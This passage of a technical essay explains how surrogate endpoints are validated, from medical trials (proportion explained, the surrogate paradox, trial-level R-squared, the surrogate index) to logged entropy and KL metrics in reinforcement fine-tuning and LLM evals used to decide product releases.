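The formula for the proportion explained allows values above 100%, such as 591%. Suppose a treatment raises S by 1, each unit of S raises Y by 2, and the treatment also changes Y by *c* through other routes. The unadjusted effect is 2 + *c* and the adjusted effect is *c*, so the proportion explained is 2 / (2 + *c*), which exceeds 100% when *c* is between −2 and 0.

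| Effect through other routes (*c*) | Total effect on Y | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| −1 | 1 | 200% |
| −1.9 | 0.1 | 2,000% |
| −3 | −1 | −200% |

The number behaves like a proportion only when the two parts of the effect have the same sign. When they nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the result can be very large.

The same division makes the intervals wide, because if the total effect could be near zero, the proportion could be huge. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains more than half of an effect. When the effect is twice its standard error, the chance is at most 39% in the cases they tabulated. The chance can reach 92% when the effect is four times its standard error, but few prevention trials find an effect that large relative to its error.

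Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the problem with a trial of interferon in 190 people who were losing their sight to macular degeneration. The surrogate was losing two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the outcome was losing three lines by a year. After adjustment for treatment, patients who had the early loss had 18.5 times the odds of the later one, with an interval from 8.9 to 38.8. But the proportion explained was 45%, with an interval from −30% to 435%. The trial had enough patients to establish a correlation but far too few to establish a surrogate. With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval for the proportion explained would have been 22% to 75%.

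Buyse and Molenberghs add that anyone who can measure the effect on the outcome precisely no longer needs a surrogate. That seems a little too pessimistic, because one expensive trial might validate a surrogate for use in many cheaper ones. Prentice allowed that a surrogate proven for one screening programme might serve for similar programmes.

Even in a big trial, adjusting for a single cholesterol reading removes only part of cholesterol's influence, because cholesterol fluctuates. A perfect surrogate would therefore look imperfect. The share of the effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale on which the effect is measured. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds.

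### Why adjusting for the surrogate can mislead

Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value can still differ, because the treatment affected which patients have that value.

Suppose half the patients in a trial are robust and half are frail. Without treatment, the robust patients have a good surrogate value and 70% survive, while the frail patients have a poor value and 30% survive. The drug gives everyone a good surrogate value but has no effect on survival. Among patients with a good value, 70% of the untreated survive because they are all robust, while 50% of the treated survive because they are a mixture of robust and frail. Adjusting for the surrogate therefore makes the drug wrongly appear to kill one patient in five by some route that bypasses the surrogate.

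The error can also make a surrogate look better than it is. Suppose the drug in this example also raises everyone's survival by 20 percentage points through a route that doesn't involve the surrogate. Then 70% of treated patients survive, the same rate as among untreated patients with a good surrogate value. Prentice's last condition holds and the proportion explained is 100%, even though the surrogate has no influence on survival and a later drug that improved only the surrogate would save nobody.

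Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the general rule that comparing patients at an observed intermediate value has no valid causal interpretation unless that value is as good as random, given the treatment and the patients' other recorded traits. Frailty violates this condition here because it affects both the surrogate and survival. Researchers deal with this problem in two main ways.

**Mediation analysis** splits a treatment's effect into an indirect part, which goes through the surrogate, and a direct part, which doesn't. To separate the two, researchers imagine a patient who takes the drug but keeps the surrogate value he or she would have had without it. In the example, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is zero. To find this from data, researchers would have to measure frailty and compare equally frail patients. They would also need some untreated frail patients with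 good surrogate values, and the example has none. In general, mediation analysis assumes that researchers have measured every important common cause of the surrogate and the outcome, and that the treatment doesn't alter those causes. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that randomising the treatment doesn't help with this, because it leaves the link between surrogate and outcome as confounded as before.

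**Principal stratification**, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, sorts patients by the two surrogate values they would have, one with the treatment and one without. This avoids the need to imagine a surrogate value that no treatment produced. The treatment can't move a patient from one group to another, so comparisons within a group are still fair. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that for a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate it wouldn't change, and some effect among the others. The surrogate for the invented drug fails this test because robust patients gain 20 points of survival with no change in their surrogate.

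Nobody can see both values for the same patient, so a treated patient with a good value might be robust or frail. Researchers have to guess from traits recorded before treatment, or assume something about how the drug works, such as that it never makes the surrogate worse. Margueritte and colleagues show that even infinitely many randomised trials couldn't establish how the effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related in individual patients.

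### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, as ACCORD illustrated. The statisticians Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia named this the surrogate paradox in 2007, and in 2013 Tyler VanderWeele described three ways it can happen.

**The treatment does harm by another route.** Suppose that

Y = 2S − 3T

and that the treatment raises S by 1. The gain through the surrogate is 2 and the direct harm is 3, so Y falls by 1. Within each group of patients, S and Y are still perfectly correlated.

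**Something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome.** Let U be general health, and suppose that

S = U + T and Y = 3U − S

Here raising S is harmful, but healthy people have a high S and a high Y, so the two rise together. The treatment again raises S by 1 and lowers Y by 1. Substituting U = S − T into the second equation gives Y = 2S − 3T, the same formula as before. A trial that records only T, S and Y would therefore produce identical data in both cases, however many patients it had.

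The difference matters for the next treatment. Suppose someone finds a way to raise S by 1 without direct harm. If the old treatment did direct harm, the new one will raise Y by 2. If general health caused the correlation, the new one will lower Y by 1.

**The treatment moves the surrogate in the wrong people.** Even with no direct harm and no common cause, averages can mislead. Take two equally large groups:

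| Group | Treatment's effect on S | Effect on Y of raising S by 1 | Treatment's effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | −1 |

On average, the treatment raises S and raising S improves Y. But the treatment raises S only in group A, where raising it makes Y worse, and does not change S in group B, where raising it would improve Y. Statisticians call this a failure of transitivity. If S had no effect on Y in group A, the treatment would be useless rather than harmful.

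VanderWeele turned the three routes into questions to ask about any proposed surrogate, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends them as a subjective check. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly? Might a common cause explain the correlation between surrogate and outcome? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome? For a firmer check, *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that rule out the paradox and can be tested on observed data.

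### From patients to training runs

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the treatment is a training change, the surrogate is a logged metric and the outcome is a target property. For example, a team might widen the upper clip limit, log policy entropy at step 200, and care about held-out accuracy at step 1,000. Prentice's last condition then requires that, among runs with the same entropy at step 200, accuracy at step 1,000 doesn't depend on the clip limit. The condition fails if the wider limit also helps the model learn rare but correct tokens in a way that entropy at step 200 doesn't reflect.

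Prentice allowed a surrogate to be the whole history of several measurements, and Margueritte and colleagues consider the condition more plausible for a set of relevant variables than for one. A team could use the curves of entropy, KL and reward variance together, but it would need many more runs to estimate how they jointly relate to accuracy.

Teams often have many logs from their standard recipe and could use them to train a predictor of final accuracy. Using that predictor to judge a new recipe assumes that the recipe doesn't change how the logs relate to accuracy. Dean and colleagues make the same point about AI models that predict patients' outcomes. This assumption is much stronger than assuming a high correlation, and testing it requires outcomes from treated patients. A training team would likewise need to measure accuracy under the new recipe at least some of the time.

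Common causes are easy to find in training. If a team pools runs from several starting models, a stronger model may have both lower entropy and higher accuracy, just as healthy patients have both a high S and a high Y. The team can remove this common cause by using one starting model throughout, but its conclusions may then apply only to that model.

Teams can also set some metrics directly. A controller that holds entropy at the same value under both recipes approximates an intervention that mediation analysis treats as hypothetical, and varying that value could help distinguish the two explanations of Y = 2S − 3T. The experiment is imperfect because an entropy bonus changes the model's updates, which may affect accuracy in ways other than through entropy.

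Transitivity can fail when training affects prompts differently. A recipe might raise entropy mostly on easy problems, where varied answers only add mistakes, and leave it low on hard ones, where the model needs to try different approaches. Average entropy would rise, but accuracy would fall. A team can check for this more easily than a doctor can, because it can give the same problem to models trained with each of the recipes being compared.

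The counterpart of a patient is a complete run with its own seed. Checkpoints from one run don't count as separate patients, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. Ten runs with 200 checkpoints each therefore provide ten independent units, not 2,000. Pooling the checkpoints also introduces correlations caused by training time. If entropy falls steadily during a run while accuracy rises, the two will correlate strongly, but accuracy will also correlate strongly with the total electricity used. Testing each run on more problems measures that run's accuracy more precisely, but doesn't show how much the result would vary with a new seed.

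Validation therefore takes many training runs. Suppose a change raises accuracy by 2 points, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five runs of each recipe, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.95, so the effect is about twice its standard error. The team would need 18 runs of each recipe, or 36 in all, to reach the four standard errors that Freedman and colleagues recommend.

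Running the same two recipes with more seeds can't show which metric will predict the effect of the next change. Margueritte and colleagues note that researchers can usually rescale any variable the treatment affects so that its average effect matches the effect on the outcome. Suppose switching from one recipe to the other lowers entropy by 0.2, raises KL by 0.1 and raises accuracy by 4 points. Multiplying the change in entropy by −20 gives the exact gain in accuracy, and so does multiplying the change in KL by 40. If the next change raises both entropy and KL, the first formula predicts a loss in accuracy and the second predicts a gain.

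## What does evidence from many interventions add?

A team that can rescale either entropy or KL to fit a single comparison of recipes needs more comparisons to choose between them. Here are invented results for the change already described (A) and four others:

| Training change | Effect on entropy | Effect on KL | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | +0.10 | +4 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.02 | +1 |
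| C | +0.2 | −0.04 | −1 |
| D | −0.1 | −0.08 | −2 |
| E | 0 | +0.05 | +3 |

The more a change raised KL, the more it raised accuracy. Entropy predicts accuracy poorly, since changes A and D both lowered entropy, but A raised accuracy by 4 points and D lowered it by 2.

Medical statisticians do the same with trials. Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes proposed the method in 1997, and Marc Buyse and colleagues gave it a general statistical form in 2000. Each trial is one point, which pairs the treatment's estimated effect on the surrogate with its estimated effect on the outcome. The statistician then fits a line through the points, usually giving larger trials more weight. Trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. With a single surrogate, it equals the squared correlation between the two sets of effects. In the table, it is 0.98 for KL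 and 0.19 for entropy. Buyse's original model estimated everything at once, but according to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, it was so slow to compute that the two-step version became preferable.

There is no natural cut-off for a good value. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a re-analysis of lung cancer trials, classed values above 0.9 as excellent, above 0.75 as very good, above 0.5 as good, above 0.25 as moderate and the rest as poor. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* explains that agencies deciding which treatments a health system will pay for rank evidence from many interventions above correlations among patients and above biological plausibility.

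Each point comes from a randomised comparison, so differences in patients' frailty can't distort it. The line through the points can still be distorted, because nobody randomises which treatments move the surrogate most. In the invented table, the changes that raised KL might all have done so by lengthening training. A change that raised KL by removing the KL penalty might then fall far from the line.

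### Validity within experiments and across them

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies this approach to products built on language models in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026). Companies score proposed changes with evals, automated tests that grade the model's answers. They can then run an A/B test, which gives the change to a random share of users and measures what those users do. Schultzberg asks when the eval result alone justifies releasing a change. Running an eval takes more resources than logging entropy, but the inference from surrogate to outcome is the same.

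He proves that a surrogate can be perfect within every experiment and useless across experiments, or the reverse.

To get a surrogate that works only within experiments, suppose every treatment affects the outcome Y entirely through the surrogate S, so that Prentice's last condition holds each time. But let the value of a unit of S differ between experiments, with these four kinds equally common:

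| Effect on S | Effect on Y of each unit of S | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +½ | +1 |
| 2 | −½ | −1 |

A treatment that raises S by 2 is as likely to do harm as one that raises it by 1. Trial-level R-squared is zero, and someone who knows only a treatment's effect on S cannot predict better than chance whether it will do harm.

For the reverse case, suppose each treatment raises S and Y by equal amounts, with some treatments raising both more than others. Suppose also that S and Y vary by chance and independently among patients on the same treatment. Effects on S then predict effects on Y perfectly. But treated patients will have a higher Y on average than untreated patients with the same S, so Prentice's last condition fails in every experiment.

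A training team could easily make the mistake of judging whether entropy is useful for comparing recipes by how well it correlates with accuracy across seeds of one recipe. Entropy may be useful even without that correlation, and a strong correlation doesn't show that it is.

### How noise hides a relation, or creates one

The effects in a real table would be estimates, and random error in them makes a relation look weaker than it is. Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support chatbot. The eval measures the share of sample tickets that the chatbot resolves correctly. The outcome is the share of real tickets that it resolves without handing over to a human or hearing from the customer again within a week.

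In the example, true effects on the eval vary between changes with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The reliability of the estimates is the true variance divided by the total variance, or 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. True effects on real tickets have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and a standard error of 0.3 as well, so their reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. If the true R-squared is 0.6, the team will observe

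0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

On the lung cancer scale, a good surrogate would look like a poor one.

The team knows its standard errors, so it can subtract the noise from each variance. The estimated eval effects have a variance of 5, of which 1 is noise, and the estimated ticket effects have a variance of 0.18, of which 0.09 is noise. The covariance between them, 0.465, needs no correction if the two errors are independent. The corrected R-squared is 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

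The correction is about right on average but imprecise. Schultzberg simulated sets of 200 interventions with a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements. The uncorrected estimates of R-squared were too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimates were too high by 0.03 on average, but each was typically off by about 0.17 in either direction.

If the errors aren't independent, noise makes the surrogate look better than it is. In the chatbot example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors raises the average corrected estimate from about 0.6 to 0.98. This risk is especially high for training teams because they usually measure entropy and accuracy on the same runs, and a lucky seed can shift both.

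The problem is common in product testing. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) analysed 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system and found many short-term metrics whose errors had a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors in the long-term outcome. They illustrate the danger with synthetic data in which the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2, but the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, which raises the observed correlation to 0.53.

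*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes a simple check for noise shared by the surrogate and outcome estimates. Analysts shuffle the records of who received each treatment, which removes every real effect. If the surrogate still seems to predict the outcome across experiments, shared noise is responsible. One remedy is to split each experiment at random and estimate the effect on the surrogate from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other, so that the errors are independent.

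### From a relation to a decision

In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a beneficial effect on the outcome with a stated confidence. Unlike R-squared, it indicates how large an improvement in the surrogate has to be before anyone should act on it.

Schultzberg calculates it for the chatbot. The team will release a change without an A/B test only if the chance that it fails to help real customers is at most 10%. The average past change gained 0.5 points on the eval and 0.05 points on real tickets. He assumes that true effects and errors are normally distributed.

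1. The covariance between the true effects is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) = 0.465.
2. Observed eval effects have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so each observed point on the eval predicts 0.465 / 5 = 0.093 points on real tickets.
3. A change that gains *x* points on the eval therefore has a predicted effect of 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5).
4. True effects scatter around this prediction with a variance of 0.09 − 0.465² / 5 = 0.0468, which is a standard deviation of 0.216.
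5. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The predicted effect must therefore be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277.
6. Solving for *x* gives 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) / 0.093 = 2.94 points.

By the same reasoning, the team can reject any change that scores below −3.02 points. Everything in between needs an A/B test. Schultzberg's results for three strengths of relation show how much testing the eval would save:

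| True R-squared | Release above (points) | Released | Rejected | Still need a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with a surrogate at the border of "excellent", more than half the decisions require measuring the outcome directly, because most changes have small effects and a small observed gain is compatible with a small loss. With an R-squared of 0.6, halving the eval's standard error lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, and doubling the standard error raises it to 5.18.

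The 10% risk applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Across all released changes, only 4.9% would fail to help, because most score above it. That margin could shrink if developers keep adjusting a change until it just passes.

These figures are calculated as if the team knew the true averages and variances. In practice it has to estimate them from past changes, and an unlucky estimate can set the threshold too low. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% target, 20% of rules built from 100 past changes released too many bad changes, compared with 6% of rules built from 400. The figures also depend on the assumption of a normal distribution. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker link between eval and outcome. The estimate of R-squared was accurate, but 26% of released changes failed to help, when the rule was supposed to keep that share to 10%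 at most.

### Which interventions belong together?

Collecting hundreds of interventions is easier if a team pools every change it has ever made. Schultzberg shows how badly this can go wrong.

Take two classes of change in which the surrogate is useless. Within each class, effects on S and Y vary independently, both with a variance of 1. Changes in one class lower S and Y by 3 on average, and changes in the other raise both by 3. Pooling them adds 3² = 9 to each variance, making it 10, and creates a covariance of 9. The pooled squared correlation is

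9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The team can tell from the surrogate which class a change belongs to, which they already knew, but it doesn't help them choose between two changes of the same class. For example, if better training data tended to raise both entropy and accuracy while aggressive learning rates lowered both, a pooled analysis would make entropy look like an excellent surrogate, even though it might be worthless for choosing between two learning rates.

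Pooling can also hide the fact that a surrogate works for one class of changes but not for another. Schultzberg simulated one class with an R-squared of 0.72 and another with 0.02, and pooling them gave 0.27. When he applied the pooled release rule to the weak class, 10.6% of the released changes failed to help, about twice the 5% target. A rule fitted to that class alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to an A/B test.

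He recommends defining the classes before estimating anything, then checking whether the line has the same slope in each and whether it predicts interventions left out of the fit. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted generally agreed that a surrogate works only among experiments of the same class. A relation learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. One participant described how people can break a relation by exploiting it. Suppose past changes that brought more users back on day 7 also brought more back on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise the day-7 figure without making anyone like the product more.

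Changes can also differ in how they affect the accuracy of the measurement. Many evals use a language model as the judge. In Schultzberg's example, the judge correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If a change gives the chatbot a style that lowers the first figure to 87%, a real gain of 2 percentage points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Testing on more tickets reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias. Swapping the underlying model might cause the bias where editing a prompt does not, which is another reason to keep the two kinds of change separate.

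### What product experiments found

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran randomised tests of alternative headlines for its articles. He used 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. A language model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what the reader would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

The ratings predicted almost none of the variation in clicks, with a corrected R-squared of 0.023. Noise can't explain this, because the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. A team can therefore measure something very precisely and still learn almost nothing about the outcome. The result isn't surprising here, since a clear headline can leave readers with no reason to click. The release threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so the rule sent every headline to an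 A/B test.

Netflix had much better results with a surrogate closer to its outcome. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days for 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but much of this agreement comes from the many versions that had no significant effect by either measure. It is more informative that the 63-day data confirmed 79% of the versions that the 14-day data would have launched, and that the 14-day data would have launched 65% of the versions that the 63-day data supported. None of the launches based on 14-day data would have been significantly harmful on the 63-day measure.

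Shorter tests may be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good versions. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for those misses, while cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many experiments.

But the Netflix surrogate was an early measurement of the outcome itself, which was a daily average over 63 days that included the first 14. The counterpart in training is using held-out accuracy at step 200 to predict held-out accuracy at step 1,000, which is much safer than using entropy at step 200. Sigerson and colleagues report that such early measurements are often hard to improve on, so a team that can take some accuracy measurements should check whether entropy adds anything to them.

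A change's early effect is sometimes the opposite of its long-term effect. The experts thought this was rare, but more likely when a change affects quality. Facebook removed some quality controls from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above the comparison group's after three months.

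Tripuraneni and colleagues studied metrics that differ from the outcome. They judge a metric by the correlation between its estimated effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = *r* / √(1 + noise variance / true variance)

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects, and the two variances are those of the metric's effects. Noise variance shrinks as the experiment grows, so the best metric depends on the experiment's size. Suppose one metric has an *r* of 0.9 and nine times as much noise variance as true variance, while another has an *r* of 0.5 and a ratio of only 0.25. Their qualities are 0.28 and 0.45, so the second metric is better. With a hundred times as many users, the qualities become 0.86 and 0.50, and the first is better. Likewise, a team with three seeds per recipe might do best with a different metric from a team with thirty.

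The Google data show the same trade-off. One metric usually agreed with the long-term outcome when both moved significantly, but it moved significantly in only 6% of tests. Another moved significantly in 37% of tests but agreed much less well. A weighted combination of metrics, adjusted to the size of each test, beat every individual metric on tests left out of the fitting, with a quality of 0.30. That is still modest, because by the researchers' formula a correlation of 0.30 gives the right sign about 60% of the time. Many of the errors, however, are on effects close to zero.

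Netflix also built a combined metric from past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company's researchers compared the new metric with the old one on 123 past tests, chosen for their similarity to the tests they expected to run. Netflix adopted the new metric and has computed it for 257 tests.

### The surrogate index

A team without many past experiments can try another method, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed in *The Surrogate Index* (2025) for policies whose results take years to appear. The surrogate index is a person's predicted long-term outcome, given several short-term measurements and traits recorded before treatment. Researchers fit the prediction to one dataset that contains long-term outcomes, and they don't need to know who in it was treated. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment and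 compare the treated and untreated averages.

This gives the right answer under three assumptions. Treatment in the new experiment must be assigned at random, or as good as randomly given the recorded traits. The short-term measurements must together meet Prentice's last condition. The relation between those measurements and the outcome must be the same in both datasets, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

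They illustrate the last two with online advertising. In data on informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advert raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, because clickbait raises that time less than it raises clicks.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised trial of a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that followed participants for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. They fitted the index to data from three other places in California and applied it to Riverside's first six quarters. From those data, it predicted a nine-year average gain of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average gain of the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points,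 which was too high because the programme's effect faded.

With only one quarter's data, however, the index predicted 1.1 points, and with three quarters' data it predicted 4.2. Without the nine-year results, researchers would not have known that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, which again requires evidence from many interventions.

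*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success, in which an index gave effect estimates after the first month that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that hidden common causes can still make the index overstate long-term effects, even when the short-term measurements carry the treatment's whole effect. Sigerson and colleagues add that the index's confidence intervals are often narrow and don't account for this kind of error. Their experts preferred surrogates learned from experiments whenever enough experiments exist.

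### What the method costs

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but Sigerson and colleagues found that many organisations have too few long experiments to learn a surrogate from. Learning a surrogate that combines several metrics takes at least one experiment for each metric, and a reliable estimate takes far more.

The experiments with outcomes may also be unrepresentative. Companies stop obviously harmful experiments early, so they have little evidence on whether a surrogate predicts harm as well as it predicts benefit. A training team that stops every run whose entropy collapses has the same gap in its records. Such selection can also make a surrogate look perfect. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the records include only changes that scored at least average on the eval. This narrows the spread of eval effects so much that subtracting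 the usual noise removes more than it should, and a true R-squared of 0.6 is estimated as 1.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, the compute needed depends on how much the changes differ in their effects. With five seeds per recipe and the 1.5-point variation between seeds assumed earlier, each estimated effect on accuracy has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 0.9), or 0.82, which is high enough. If the changes are small tweaks and that standard deviation is 0.5 points, the reliability drops to 0.22. Even in the favourable case, testing 200 changes with five new runs of both recipes for each change would take 2,000 runs, each continued until the team can measure the target property. Small models would need much less compute, but the team would then have to do some large runs to find out whether the relation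 still holds at the model size it cares about.

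## Does the logged number measure what its name says?

A rule such as "adopt any change that raises entropy by 0.2" is useful to a second team only if both teams' software calculates entropy the same way. Hospitals can share an HbA1c target because laboratories calibrate their tests against a common standard. Entropy and KL have exact definitions, but the logged values can differ severalfold for the same model.

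### KL in two directions

KL as defined earlier averages over what the trained model writes. Researchers call this reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two models and averages over what the starting model writes:

forward KL = Σ π_ref log(π_ref / π)

If the starting model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.999 and 0.001, reverse KL is 0.685 and forward KL is 2.76. As the second probability falls further towards zero, reverse KL never exceeds 0.693, but forward KL grows without limit. If training instead changed the probabilities from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.5 each, the two KL values would swap. Reverse KL therefore mainly penalises a model for giving answers it almost never gave before, and forward KL mainly penalises it for no longer giving answers it used to give.

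*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the original GRPO objective and popular software such as verl use reverse KL. A team that monitors reverse KL for lost skills is therefore using the KL direction less sensitive to them.

### Estimating KL from samples

Software estimates reverse KL from the tokens that the trained model happened to write. Let α be π / π_ref for one such token. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained the formulas now in common use:

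k1 = log α

k2 = ½ (log α)²

k3 = 1/α + log α − 1

k1 is the definition of KL applied to one token. It is right on average but can be negative for a single token. k2 is never negative, but its average differs from the KL. k3 adds to k1 the term 1/α − 1, which averages zero, so k3 is both right on average and never negative. DeepSeekMath used k3.

Take a starting model that gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. For three different trained models, this is the average and standard deviation of each formula on a single sampled token:

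| Trained probabilities | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.005 ± 0.100 | 0.005 ± 0.0005 | 0.005 ± 0.0007 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.685 | 0.685 ± 0.218 | 0.259 ± 0.603 | 0.685 ± 15.6 |

While the model is close to its starting point, k3 is about 150 times less noisy than k1. After a large change, k3 can be far noisier than k1. In the last row, a batch of 500 tokens has a 61% chance of not containing the rare token, in which case k3 gives 0.19. If the rare token appears once, k3 gives 1.18. A spike in logged KL can therefore come from one token, with no change in the model.

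In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found that k3 failed this way on GPT-2, a small language model they had tuned to write positive film reviews. With one sampled review for each of 512 prompts, k1 estimated the KL at 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 estimated it at 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The failure came from occasional negative reviews, which had a high probability under the starting model and a very low one under the tuned model. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing the ratio. They recommend calculating the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of the sampled answer, which cut the standard deviation to 0.11.

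k2 suits small samples better than large ones. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that it had a smaller error than k1 when samples were few, but that its bias remained however many samples were added.

k3 is right only if the trained model wrote the tokens. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that on tokens from any other source the result "no longer estimates either KL divergence". In the middle row of the table, reverse KL is 0.37 and forward KL is 0.51, but on tokens that the starting model wrote, k3 averages 1.27.

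A formula that logs KL correctly may still not work as intended when used as a penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the k3 estimator gives a biased gradient in either the reward or the loss. Two teams using the same penalty coefficient may therefore be restraining their models by different amounts.

### Averages over what?

The KL estimate for a whole answer is the sum of the estimates for its tokens. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and a total KL of 10, and another has 900 tokens and a total of 9. Averaging the totals gives 9.5, averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.019, and averaging within each answer and then across answers, as the GRPO objective does, gives 0.055. Totals also grow as answers get longer, even if the average KL per token stays the same.

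KL also depends on the prompts. A model could have a high KL on the maths problems in its training set and almost none on French conversation, or the reverse, and a log that covers only the training prompts wouldn't show the difference.

Published results about "KL" therefore often concern different quantities. The 6.76 for film reviews is the KL between a tuned model and its starting point, totalled over each answer. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports a "deviation" of 1.9 for one method. This is the next-token KL, on fixed text, between models that different methods produced from the same starting point, divided by the KL between two separate runs of one method. Comparing the sizes of these two numbers would be meaningless.

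### Entropy of tokens and entropy of answers

Policy entropy is an average over tokens, but people often use it to judge how varied the answers are. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) measure the variety of answers directly, with semantic entropy. For each problem, they sample several answers, group those with the same final result, add up the probabilities in each group, and calculate the entropy across groups.

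Token entropy and semantic entropy can differ greatly. If a model words its solution in a hundred ways but always answers 42, token entropy is high and semantic entropy is zero. If a 1,000-token answer is predictable except for one 50/50 choice between two methods that give different results, semantic entropy is 0.69 and average token entropy is 0.0007.

Under the formula that Cao and colleagues give, semantic entropy can be close to zero even if half the sampled answers reach one result and half reach another. The formula weights each answer by its probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One long answer can easily be thousands of times as probable as another, so it would take almost all the weight. Counting the answers instead would give an entropy of 0.69.

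Average token entropy also depends on how much of the text is predictable. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that 30–40% of the tokens in their experiments had a probability above about 0.9999999. Many of these were formatting or programming syntax. Suppose a 200-token answer has a total entropy of 10, or 0.05 per token. If the model learns to copy out the problem first, which adds 200 nearly certain tokens, the average falls to 0.025 even though the model explores as much as before.

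Sampling temperature also affects the logged entropy. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.45 at a temperature of 0.6. Software can avoid this by calculating entropy before it applies the temperature. Even then, a lower temperature makes the model write more predictable text, which changes the positions that go into the average.

### Rounding that changes entropy

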